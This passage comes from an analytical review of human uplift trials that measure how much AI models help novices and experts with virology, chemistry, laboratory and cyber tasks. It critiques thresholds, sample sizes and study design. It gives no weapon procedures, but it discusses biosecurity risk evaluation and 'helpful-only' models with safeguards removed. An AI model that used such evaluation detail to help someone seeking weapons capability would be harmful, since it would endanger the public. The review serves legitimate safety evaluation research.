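| Opus 4, weapons acquisition | Up to 2 days | 0.25 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 4.0 | 51% |
| Opus 4, virology | 2 days | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 3.7 | 31% |
| Opus 4.5, virology | 16 hours over 4 days | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 2.9 | 50% |
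| Mythos Preview, virology | 16 hours over 3 days | 0.37 (reported) | 0.64 (reported) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 43% |

The share of the gap closed can't be read as a trend either, because it also depends on the task and the participants. But looking only at the ratio can hide a large change in that share. In virology, the ratio rose by less than a tenth between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, while the share of the gap closed rose from 31% to 50%.

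Ratios are harder to use for long trials because extra time raises the control group's score, which lowers the largest possible ratio. Once the control group's score reaches 0.5, no model can more than double it, so no result could exceed a threshold like the one in the Opus 4.5 trial. A developer that lengthened its trials to make them more realistic, but kept the same ratio as its threshold, would be less likely to get a warning.

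Anthropic's policy measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. A control group using the 2026 web, including its AI-written search results, probably scores above that baseline, which lowers the uplift ratio.

### Counting critical failures

A count of critical failures avoids the problem with ratios because it depends only on the model group. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered the threshold for this count from 4.5 failures to 1.8, or from 25% of the 18 possible failures to 10%. It said the lower figure better represents the obstacles people would meet when carrying out a complex protocol in a laboratory.

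If each of the 18 failures is equally likely and independent of the others, people who average 4.5 failures have about a 0.6% chance (0.75^18) of producing a protocol with none. For people who average 1.8, the chance is about 15% (0.9^18). These figures are rough because real mistakes are not independent, but they suggest that a group could pass the old threshold even if hardly any of its protocols would work.

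In the next result, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have passed the old threshold but was far from the new one. Anthropic had published the new threshold in the card for Opus 4.6. That model passed neither threshold, so the change did not affect its outcome.

Like the ratio, the count of critical failures describes what people handed in after a fixed number of hours. A protocol with even one critical failure will not work as written, but someone with several months could try it, see it fail and revise it. A 16-hour exercise on paper gives people no such feedback. The count also gives equal weight to a mistake that takes an afternoon to find and one that would stop an attacker for a year.

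### Versions without safeguards and early snapshots

Anthropic runs these trials on what it calls a "helpful-only" version of the model, with its safeguards removed. This avoids the refusals that complicated RAND's result. Anthropic's results apply most directly to attackers who have stolen the model or found a reliable way around its safeguards, and probably overstate how much help ordinary users can get from the released version.

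However, a model does not always perform at its best when its safeguards are removed. In one automated virology test, Anthropic found that the final versions of the Claude 4 models, with their safeguards, did better than the helpful-only versions. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version still sometimes refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. It judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

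The trials also take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic usually runs them on an earlier snapshot while development continues. For Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it compared the snapshots on automated tests and concluded that the earlier one was about as capable as the final model in the relevant respects. This is an imperfect check because the trials depend on how well people use the model. For Mythos 5, it made no direct comparison with the helpful-only snapshot but expected the two to be broadly similar.

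The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that a later model is not always more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which came out in June.

### From ratios to replacing experts

In 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to tie decisions less closely to single thresholds and put more weight on an overall assessment of risk. The new version defines two capabilities of concern. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 is the ability to help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

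Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1 and applied strong protections anyway, so it no longer needed an uplift trial to settle that question and turned its attention to CB-2. It asked ten biologists with doctorates to spend up to 16 hours planning a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if graders judged it credible, substantially improved by the model, and better than what earlier models had produced, but no plan met that standard.

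The list of evaluations for Mythos 5 does not include the virology protocol trial, the only task that Anthropic had repeated across several models. Anthropic instead ran the scenario exercise with five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three with the internet alone. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but a control group of three is too small to reliably estimate the size of the uplift.

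The strongest result came from a defensive exercise on protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models for 16 hours, using the final version of Mythos 5. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one.

Expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. At eight hours a day, the average comes to 580 hours, about 36 times as long as the teams had. No team did the work without AI, so this figure is the graders' opinion, not a measurement. It also covers only speed, not what a team could do with the model in 72 days. Anthropic's trials have not tested that longer period, which would be closer to the conditions of a patient attacker.

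Anthropic also changed its definition of CB-2. When it assessed Mythos Preview, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a team with moderate resources and expert support. For Mythos 5, the model had to be able to replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach this threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up such a team's work on a novel weapon and materially improve its chances of success.

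Anthropic now accounts for attackers who have more time differently than under the 2025 thresholds. It assumes a capable and well-funded team from the start, and asks whether the model removes an obstacle that the team could not remove by itself. It answered no mainly because Mythos 5 was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. If that is right, more hours with the model would help less than one might expect, since a team would still have to find and fix the errors itself. Reviewers also found that the model lost track of constraints during long sessions. Anthropic expects that better software and prompting could largely solve this, so an attacker willing to work on the setup might get more from long use than the participants did.

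The weakness of the newer approach is that it relies on the opinions of a few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the review notes that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three rating the model's help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. The reviewers suspect that a budget of one million tokens held the model back in one automated test, and they estimate that the people it was compared with had two to ten times the resources.

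### Trials by other developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic, the one for Opus 4. It listed none for the other six companies, which were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The count appears to cover only the companies' newer models, since OpenAI and Meta had both reported trials in 2024.

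The comparison did not cover government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic drew on the institute's analysis of chemical risks when it assessed Opus 4, but the system card gives no results from a human trial by the institute.

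## Computer-based biology tasks with answers recorded every half hour

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, asked participants for their best answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 100 every 30 minutes. Their study gives direct evidence of how uplift changes while people work, though only over a few hours. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic graded the work that people handed in at the end, which doesn't show how participants progressed.

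### Participants, tasks and time limits

The 57 novices belonged to two cohorts. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between using models on one task and only the internet on the next. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most completed a single coding or design task.

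| Task set | Cohort | Time limit per task | Tasks | Participants per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-science | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-science | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Non-science | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | Non-science | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Non-science | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |
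| World Class Biology | Non-science | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Science | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
| Long-Form Virology | Science | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |

By these figures, the ten people in the smaller cohort made nearly 400 attempts, or about 40 each, and produced all the human results for six of the eight task sets. Despite the many attempts, results from only ten people reveal little about novices in general. Some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most novices would.

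Alternating between conditions largely cancels out differences in ability between people. But anything a participant learned from a model on one task could help on the next task without it, which would raise the control scores and make uplift look smaller.

The 13 hours for Long-Form Virology are the sum of separate limits: two hours to read, one hour for the first of six parts, and two hours for each of the other five. The six hours for a World Class Biology question covered up to five smaller questions. The study gave people much longer than a benchmark query takes, but far less than the 80 hours available to RAND's participants.

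### Accuracy with and without models

Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight task sets. Zhang and colleagues report an overall odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), equivalent to a risk ratio of about 3.5. For a control group with 5% accuracy, the ends of that interval correspond to risk ratios of about 2.4 and 5.3.

The overall accuracy rates, about 5% without models and 17% with them, are adjusted for variability and are not typical scores. Average scores on the Virology Capabilities Test were 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they were 10.4% and 41.3%. Uplift was larger on the virology test as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0) but larger on the pathogen test in percentage points (31 against 23).

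The biggest difference was on one of the three coding tasks, where the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. Fifteen people were assigned to this task, so the scores are consistent with pass-or-fail scoring in which seven of nine people succeeded with models and one of six succeeded without. If so, different results for two or three people would have changed the gap considerably. On another coding task, both groups scored zero, so five hours with these models was not enough to show any uplift.

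Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. They scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the virology test and 41.3% against 31.0% on the pathogen test, but only 25.3% against 32.5% on the molecular biology test. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time cannot explain the whole result, because novices without models had the same limit and scored far below the experts on the virology and pathogen tests. But experts with 90 minutes might have outscored the novices with models.

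All of these results concern work at a computer. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the model group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the control group. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the two trials and concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. That is a reasonable reading, but the trials also differed in length, participants and tasks, so the comparison is not controlled. The commentary also raises a case that neither trial tested, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out.

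### How scores changed during a task

Participants with models scored higher over time on most task sets, including World Class Biology, the pathogen test and the coding task with the largest difference. Control scores stayed nearly flat. The main exception was Long-Form Virology, where scores with models fell slightly. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, writes in its summary that the advantage from models "often grew as participants spent longer on a task".

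A shorter trial would have found less uplift on most of these tasks. The curves also suggest that the control group does not quickly catch up when given time to search, at least within the first few hours. If the curves continued in the same direction, a longer trial would find more uplift.

Four of the eight task sets had a 90-minute limit, which allows at most three half-hourly answers per attempt. Three answers can show that a score rose, but not whether it was about to level off.

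The control group's curve can also stay flat while its participants learn. Each question on the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests came with a list of four to ten statements, and a fully correct answer had to include all the true ones and no others. Someone choosing at random would succeed between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024, depending on the length of the list. The control group's 5.1% on the virology test is within that range. A participant could go from knowing nothing to judging nine statements out of ten correctly and still get no credit.

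Zhang and colleagues partly dealt with this by also counting the changes each answer needed to become correct. The model group's answers needed fewer changes at every checkpoint, so the group's lead did not depend on the strict scoring.

Some control participants were still learning the basics when they ran out of time. One watched a whole video course to understand a standard method for comparing genetic sequences. Such learning helps little in a five-hour task but could help a lot over several months. The control curve might therefore stay flat for hours or days and then rise, and a trial of this length would record only the flat part. How far researchers can extend such curves depends on assumptions that a later section examines.

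### Stopping before the time limit

Participants could end a task early if they decided they had made no real progress since their previous half-hourly answer. This makes the curves harder to interpret, because the later points depend on how the analysis treats people who stopped.

One method is to carry each person's last answer forward. The curve then flattens as people leave, whether or not they could have improved. The other is to average the scores of only the people still working, but then the average can change even if nobody's answer does. Suppose ten people answer at 30 minutes and two are right. The average among those remaining rises from 20% to 40% if five people with wrong answers then give up, or falls to zero if the two with right answers submit and leave instead.

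The rule may also have affected the two groups differently. Participants knew whether they had models, since there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectations could have biased the results. Several control participants wrote that a model would have made their task easier, and people who believe they lack the right tool may decide sooner that they are stuck. Most of those who did the written tasks were also staff paid hourly with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little to gain from persisting with a difficult question.

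A real attacker with a strong motive would be less likely to stop after one unproductive half-hour. The study overstates the uplift a persistent attacker would get if control participants gave up on problems they would eventually have solved, but it could understate that uplift if participants with models stopped early because they trusted a wrong answer. The confidence ratings suggest that some participants with models did stop early for this reason. When they reported 100% confidence, their average accuracy was only about 45%, compared with roughly 35% for equally confident control participants.

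A future study could separate these effects by choosing some participants at random and requiring them to work until the time limit.

### The long virology task

On Long-Form Virology, the control group averaged 0.582 and the model group 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups did equally well on the first of the six parts. The model group did better on the fourth, and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth. Because participants completed the parts in order, the slight fall in the model group's score over time may partly reflect which part they had reached rather than harm from longer use of the model.

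Zhang and colleagues think uplift was missing mainly because they gave both groups a paper describing the laboratory system behind the task. Participants therefore had to interpret a source instead of finding one. One control participant wrote that a model "wasn't as necessary for this one" because the task involved less searching and summarising.

If this explanation is right, uplift might shrink as trials get longer, the opposite of the pattern on most of the other task sets. An attacker with several months and an ordinary search engine might eventually find the key paper alone, so giving it to the control group would have an effect similar to giving that group much more time. But with only 15 participants, the result could also be due to chance, and the study had no group that attempted the task without the paper.

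The participants' instructions also mistakenly left out a required element of the last part, which accounted for three of the ten marking criteria, so the researchers marked participants on the other seven. Both groups had the same instructions, so the comparison between them is still fair. However, comparing them with models working alone is unfair, because the models were marked on all ten criteria.

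### Access limits and actual use

The limit of one Deep Research request an hour probably had little effect on most tasks, because participants in the model condition used the tool on only 37.5% of their tasks. The limit could still have mattered on tasks where people relied heavily on Deep Research, especially the 90-minute ones, which allowed only one or two reports.

Zhang and colleagues also found no significant effect from adding a stronger model midway. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection, but only 11% of participants used it. If that percentage refers to all 57 participants, about six people used the model, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The study therefore doesn't rule out that a stronger model would make a difference, but it shows that people may not switch to one when they can. The most popular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received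 about a third of all messages.

Safeguards do not seem to have been a major obstacle, since nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with them.

### Models alone and novices with models

Models working alone often scored higher than novices who could use several models for up to 90 minutes. On the multiple-choice tests, the models working alone answered each question from a single prompt with no worked examples. The table compares average scores on the four task sets for which the paper discusses this gap in detail. For the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, the model-only scores appear to be those of the best model.

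| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 on average; 0.211 for the best |

On the molecular biology test, a novice who pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer would have scored nearly twice the novices' average, without needing more hours or queries. This suggests that skill in using the models limited scores more than time or the number of queries did, at least on the first two task sets in the table.

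This skill includes choosing a model, which is hard for someone who cannot judge the answers. Researchers can identify the best model afterwards because they have the answer key, but a novice sees only several plausible replies. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty about which to believe, and 83% described checking a model's output. These shares match fractions of 77, not of 57, so the paper probably counted some people more than once. Checking is normally sensible, but a novice who checks a correct answer against a source they half understand may replace it with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

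Participants did not always recognise how the models helped them. They most often rated explanations and finding information as the most useful kinds of help, and only 12% chose error detection. But when the researchers used a language model to classify participants' written notes, model access was associated with a large increase in corrections of major errors and no clear change in independent explanation.

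The results on Humanity's Last Exam seem to show the reverse, with novices adding something the models lacked. Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth use is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The results cover 18 questions with one participant each, so they are weak evidence that novices improve on what models can do alone.

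Scale Labs concludes that risk depends on how people use a model as well as on the model's capability. For an attacker with months to spare, it matters whether skill at using models improves with practice. If it does, a trial lasting a few hours understates the uplift a regular user would eventually get from the same model. Otherwise, extra time with the same models would add less than the rising curves suggest. The laboratory trials offer separate evidence on whether heavier users do better. In this study, the ten people who alternated between conditions each completed about 20 tasks with models, so comparing their earliest tasks with their latest would be a simple first test.

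## Laboratory trials lasting days or weeks

Laboratory work requires people to handle equipment, keep samples alive for days and notice when something has gone wrong, which written plans and computer tasks do not. Few uplift trials have tested these skills, and most of those were small or short. The main exception is the trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Each participant had 156 working hours, nearly twice the maximum for a member of a RAND team.

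### Five tasks in eight weeks

The 153 participants met the trial's definition of novices but were not typical of the public. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, on a scale where the population average is 100. Most participants had very little laboratory experience, and 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey about it.

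Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence, stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic code. Each participant had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Staff taught them safety but gave no technical help.

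Participants could attempt a task as many times as they liked, but the length of the trial and the order of the tasks limited their time. Spread evenly over five tasks, 156 hours is about 31 hours each. Participants had to reach a minimum standard in measuring liquids, or spend ten days trying, before they could move on. Only those who had grown cells could attempt the virus task. The RNA task opened at session 23, which left at most 17 sessions, or 68 hours, to divide between it and their other tasks.

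Assessors tested the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

### Results by task

| Task | Control group | Model group | Difference in points | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | +4.2 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
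| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), but that was on a one-sided test for improvement, which reaches significance more easily than the usual two-sided test.

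Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without. The difference was significant (p = 0.025), but the evidence is weaker than it appears because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also built a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They had not planned this analysis before the trial. They estimated that access to the models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

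In the same analysis, the estimate of how much the models help people complete the core sequence is 1.32, not 1.42, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimated chance that the models helped at all is about 86% for a typical task and 78% for the core sequence.

Fewer people in the model group finished, but the core estimate is above 1 because the analysis also draws on the separate tasks, where the model group mostly did better. This is a sensible way to use scarce data, but it assumes that the models' effects on different tasks are related. The DNA task may be an exception, since the models often gave wrong answers there.

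### Why nine completions reveal so little

Hong and colleagues sized the trial to detect a rise in core completions from about 19% to 40%. The control group's actual rate was about a third of the expected rate. They calculate that, at the actual rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Doubling the odds from 6.6% gives a success rate of about 12%, and tripling them gives about 17%. If a model had nearly doubled the number of people who could finish, the trial would have missed the effect about two times out of three. The control group had five completions and the model group had four. With five in the control group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant.

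The trial rules out a difference in success rates as large as the one the researchers had planned for. They had planned for about 22 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9. However, the risk ratio they had planned for, about 2.15, lies inside the interval for that ratio. Active Site's statement that the data give some confidence that there was no large effect is therefore well supported for the number of extra people who succeeded within eight weeks, but poorly supported for the ratio.

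Success was also concentrated in a few people. In the control group, 18% passed the DNA task and 12% passed the virus task. If those successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have passed both, but five completed the whole sequence. The same calculation for the model group gives about two people, but four completed the sequence. A few participants were apparently good at all the tasks, and the number of them in each group was due to chance.

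Differences in ability also mattered on the easier work. On the cell-growing task, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of success, while those with access to the models had about 1.8 times the odds. A trial needs many participants, or a task that many of them can finish, to separate a model's effect from ability differences of that size.

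### Progress that the deadline cut off

A success rate does not distinguish between participants who were one step from finishing and those who never started. To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group than of the control group reached each step except the final step of the DNA task. Active Site's summary gives this result as 16 of 17 steps rather than 21 of 22, and 17 matches the number of steps in the core sequence alone.

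The 21 wins out of 22 are weaker evidence than they appear. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that gets ahead at the start will tend to stay ahead. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task.

The researchers also defined an intermediate milestone for each task before the trial. On the DNA and RNA tasks, participants had to meet the milestone to succeed, so the difference between the two counts is the number of people who met the milestone but did not succeed.

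| Task | Group | Reached milestone | Succeeded | Reached milestone only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling DNA | Control | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Assembling DNA | Model | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| Measuring RNA | Control | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Measuring RNA | Model | 14 | 8 | 6 |

When time ran out, the model group had 16 such partial successes on these two tasks and the control group had six. If half of them had become full successes with a few more weeks, the model group's DNA successes would have risen from 12 to 17 and the control group's from 14 to 16. For RNA, the model group would have gone from 8 to 11 and the control group from 5 to 6. If so, the eight-week limit reduced the measured uplift.

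A less alarming explanation is that the models may have helped weaker participants reach a stage they could not get past. Most people in the control group who reached the DNA milestone were able to finish, compared with only about half of those in the model group who reached it. In participants' chat records, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group made its first requests for materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

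More time would help a person in that position only if they could find the mistake. The trial doesn't show how many could have.

The cell-growing task gives the clearest evidence on speed. The published difference of about six days is between group averages that count people who never succeeded as having taken the whole period, so it reflects both faster and more frequent success. Half of the model group had succeeded by day 31 and half of the control group by day 45, though both dates are uncertain by a week or more.

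The model group also needed fewer attempts, with a median of three compared with four. Each failed attempt takes days, so an attacker who avoided one would save calendar time, even if total working hours hardly changed.

There was no such difference in speed for the core sequence. The published averages imply that the nine people who completed it finished, on average, about two and a half weeks before the trial ended. People could have been finishing slowly but steadily, and would have kept doing so in a longer trial, or a few unusually able people could have finished early with nobody else close to finishing. The averages fit both explanations equally well.

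### Heavy and light use of the models

The model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. Total use within the group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. If more use led to more success, one might expect the heavier users to have done better.

Hong and colleagues analysed the cell-growing task, the only core task with enough successes to do so, and found no significant link between success and the average number of tokens a person used per session. They take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to better outcomes.

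The estimate is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. A participant who used one standard deviation more tokens had 1.39 times the odds of success, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Starting from the group's success rate of 69%, those odds ratios correspond to a rate of 75%, with a range from 61% to 86%. The data are compatible with heavier use lowering the success rate somewhat or raising it a great deal.

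The main problem is that participants chose how much to use the models, which a larger sample would not have fixed. People who are struggling may ask more questions. Suppose half of a group finds a task easy and has a 70% chance of success with light use of a model. The other half finds it hard and would have a 50% chance with light use, but heavy use raises its chance to 70%. Heavy and light users would then succeed equally often, even though heavy use had added 20 percentage points for everyone who tried it. The comparison could also overstate the benefit of heavy use if the most motivated participants both used the models more and worked harder at everything else.

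Token counts are also a rough measure of how much a model helped. The count covers all five tasks, so it includes questions about DNA that could not have helped anyone grow cells. One well-chosen question may help more than a long exchange in which a model repeats a mistake. The number of images people uploaded did not predict success either, but 40% of the model group never uploaded one.

Most importantly, the comparison is about use, not access, because everyone in the model group could use the same models for the same hours. To test whether an access limit matters, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by giving some people ten prompts a session and others as many as they liked. Hong and colleagues did not do this, so their result can't show that an attacker would gain nothing from round-the-clock access.

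The trial is equally uninformative about newer models. GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 sessions (48 hours), and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five (20 hours). By the time GPT-5 arrived, half the model group had already succeeded at growing cells. Any benefit from the newer models would have had to appear in the harder tasks, among people who were already partway through their work and used to other models.

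### Reasons the trial may understate uplift

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, points out that a trial like this measures both a model's capabilities and participants' skill at using them. All participants had four hours of general training in using models before the researchers assigned them to groups. It covered writing prompts and uploading images but did not use examples from the study. METR thinks many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models effectively.

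Between week 2 and week 8, participants in the model group came to see the models as less useful, while those in the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text, so more hours with a text-based chatbot might do little to teach them.

A better interface might help, though the evidence is mixed. Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality or software that guides the user's prompts. METR adds that outside developers can take months, longer than this trial lasted, to build tools that make a new model more useful. But researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, preparing their own pilot, first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. It also kept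 telling them to press a red button on machines without one.

The age of the models is a stronger reason to expect more uplift today, since all of them date from August 2025 or earlier. Hong and colleagues also mention Biomni Lab, a specialised biology system that became available after their study and makes fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences. Such errors held participants back on the DNA task.

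The effect of the ban on studying at home is less clear. A real attacker would read in the evenings, and the ban probably lowered success rates in both groups. Whether it also reduced uplift depends on which group would have gained more from the extra study. Participants with a model could have planned the next session in detail, but those without one could have watched more of the videos that both groups found very useful.

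The researchers also barred both groups from asking questions on forums or contacting anyone for advice. Without that rule, the difference between the groups could have been smaller, because a knowledgeable stranger can answer some of the same questions as a model.

### Reasons it may overstate what novices could do

The trial supplied much of what an attacker would have to obtain alone. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, and they could see what was available from an inventory, though it included irrelevant items. They received separate tasks with clear goals and never had to combine the results into a complete project. Some tasks were simpler than the real work, and the harmless virus is easier to make than some viruses that cause disease.

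The researchers also relaxed two standards. On the second day, they introduced an easier standard for measuring liquids so that more people could move on. After the sessions ended, but before they knew which group each person belonged to, they lowered the pass mark for the virus task to match what their own staff could achieve with the small amounts of material supplied. The same rules applied to both groups, so neither change favoured the group with model access, but both raised the published success rates.

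All of this affects how many people succeed, which is different from how much a model helps them. If only one novice in ten could set up a laboratory, with or without a model, the completion rates in both groups would fall to a tenth of those in the trial. The percentage-point difference would also fall to a tenth, but the risk ratio would stay the same. If models also helped people set up the laboratory, the ratio would be higher than in the trial.

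The models' filters were off, so the result, like those of Anthropic's trials, applies better to someone who has bypassed the safeguards than to an ordinary user.

These considerations affect different quantities, so they do not cancel out. The completion rates of 5% to 7% probably overestimate what unaided novices could achieve outside a supplied laboratory. The estimated ratio of 1.3 or 1.4 may well be too low for a practised user with a current model. METR says that nobody yet knows whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

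### Two smaller pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes the Los Alamos pilot, which lasted days instead of weeks. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model, which the researchers encouraged them to use with its deep research mode. The task took about three days, and everyone could try it twice.

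On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. The risk ratio fell from 3 after one attempt to 1.3 after two because the control group partly caught up.

The pilot provides only weak evidence that extra time reduces uplift. An expert offered help to anyone who was stuck and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. For the control group, this advice may have replaced some of the help that the other participants got from the model. With five people in each group, one person's result also changes the group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

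The choice of outcome also mattered. The researchers detected the protein in samples from only three people with the model and two without. One person in each group had completed every step but did not make the product.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because most of the control group could do it. They recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without a model, and suggest that researchers could create the difficulty artificially with a tight time limit or missing materials. A tight time limit would make uplift easier to detect, but it would also limit the result to people in a hurry. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a task can also be so hard that even the model group fails.

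They also propose an unusual way to choose a study's size, based on how likely an attacker is to give up after a failure. For someone with a 1% chance of giving up each time, they suggest at least 100 people in the model group. Such a person would make 100 attempts on average if none succeeded. The pilot allowed two attempts. Hong and colleagues' trial set no limit, but participants who succeeded at the three hardest tasks typically needed only two. The suggested sample would test more people, but it would not make any of them persist for 100 attempts.

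Anthropic ran an even smaller laboratory pilot in 2024, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to make a difference. The company took this as a hint that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many people think, and it then co-sponsored the Active Site trial to investigate further.

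That hint held up for growing cells but not for the harder tasks. In the larger trial, 55% of the control group grew cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected for a task that people traditionally learn from a mentor.

| Study | Participants | Time allowed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, run in 2024 | 8 | Not stated | A version of Claude | No sign of uplift; both groups did well |
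| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | Two attempts at a three-day task | o1 | Completed all steps: 4 of 5 with the model, 3 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | 156 hours over 8 weeks | Several, from mid-2025 | Core sequence: 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |

None of the three studies tested experts, who might need less time to recognise a model's mistakes. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models released that year. The newest models in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025.

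## Cyber trials

Trials of cyber attacks can come closer to the real task than trials in biology, because researchers can build a vulnerable computer system, let people break into it and record how far they get. The usual format is capture the flag, in which participants attack such systems and prove they succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text. Few of these exercises have compared people with and without a model. Meta published one such trial in 2024 and RAND another in 2026, but no other developer, government body or university appears to have published a controlled trial of attack tasks. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested defensive tasks instead, and found that a model helped 58 people make fewer mistakes in spotting phishing emails and network intrusions.

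### Meta's two one-hour stages

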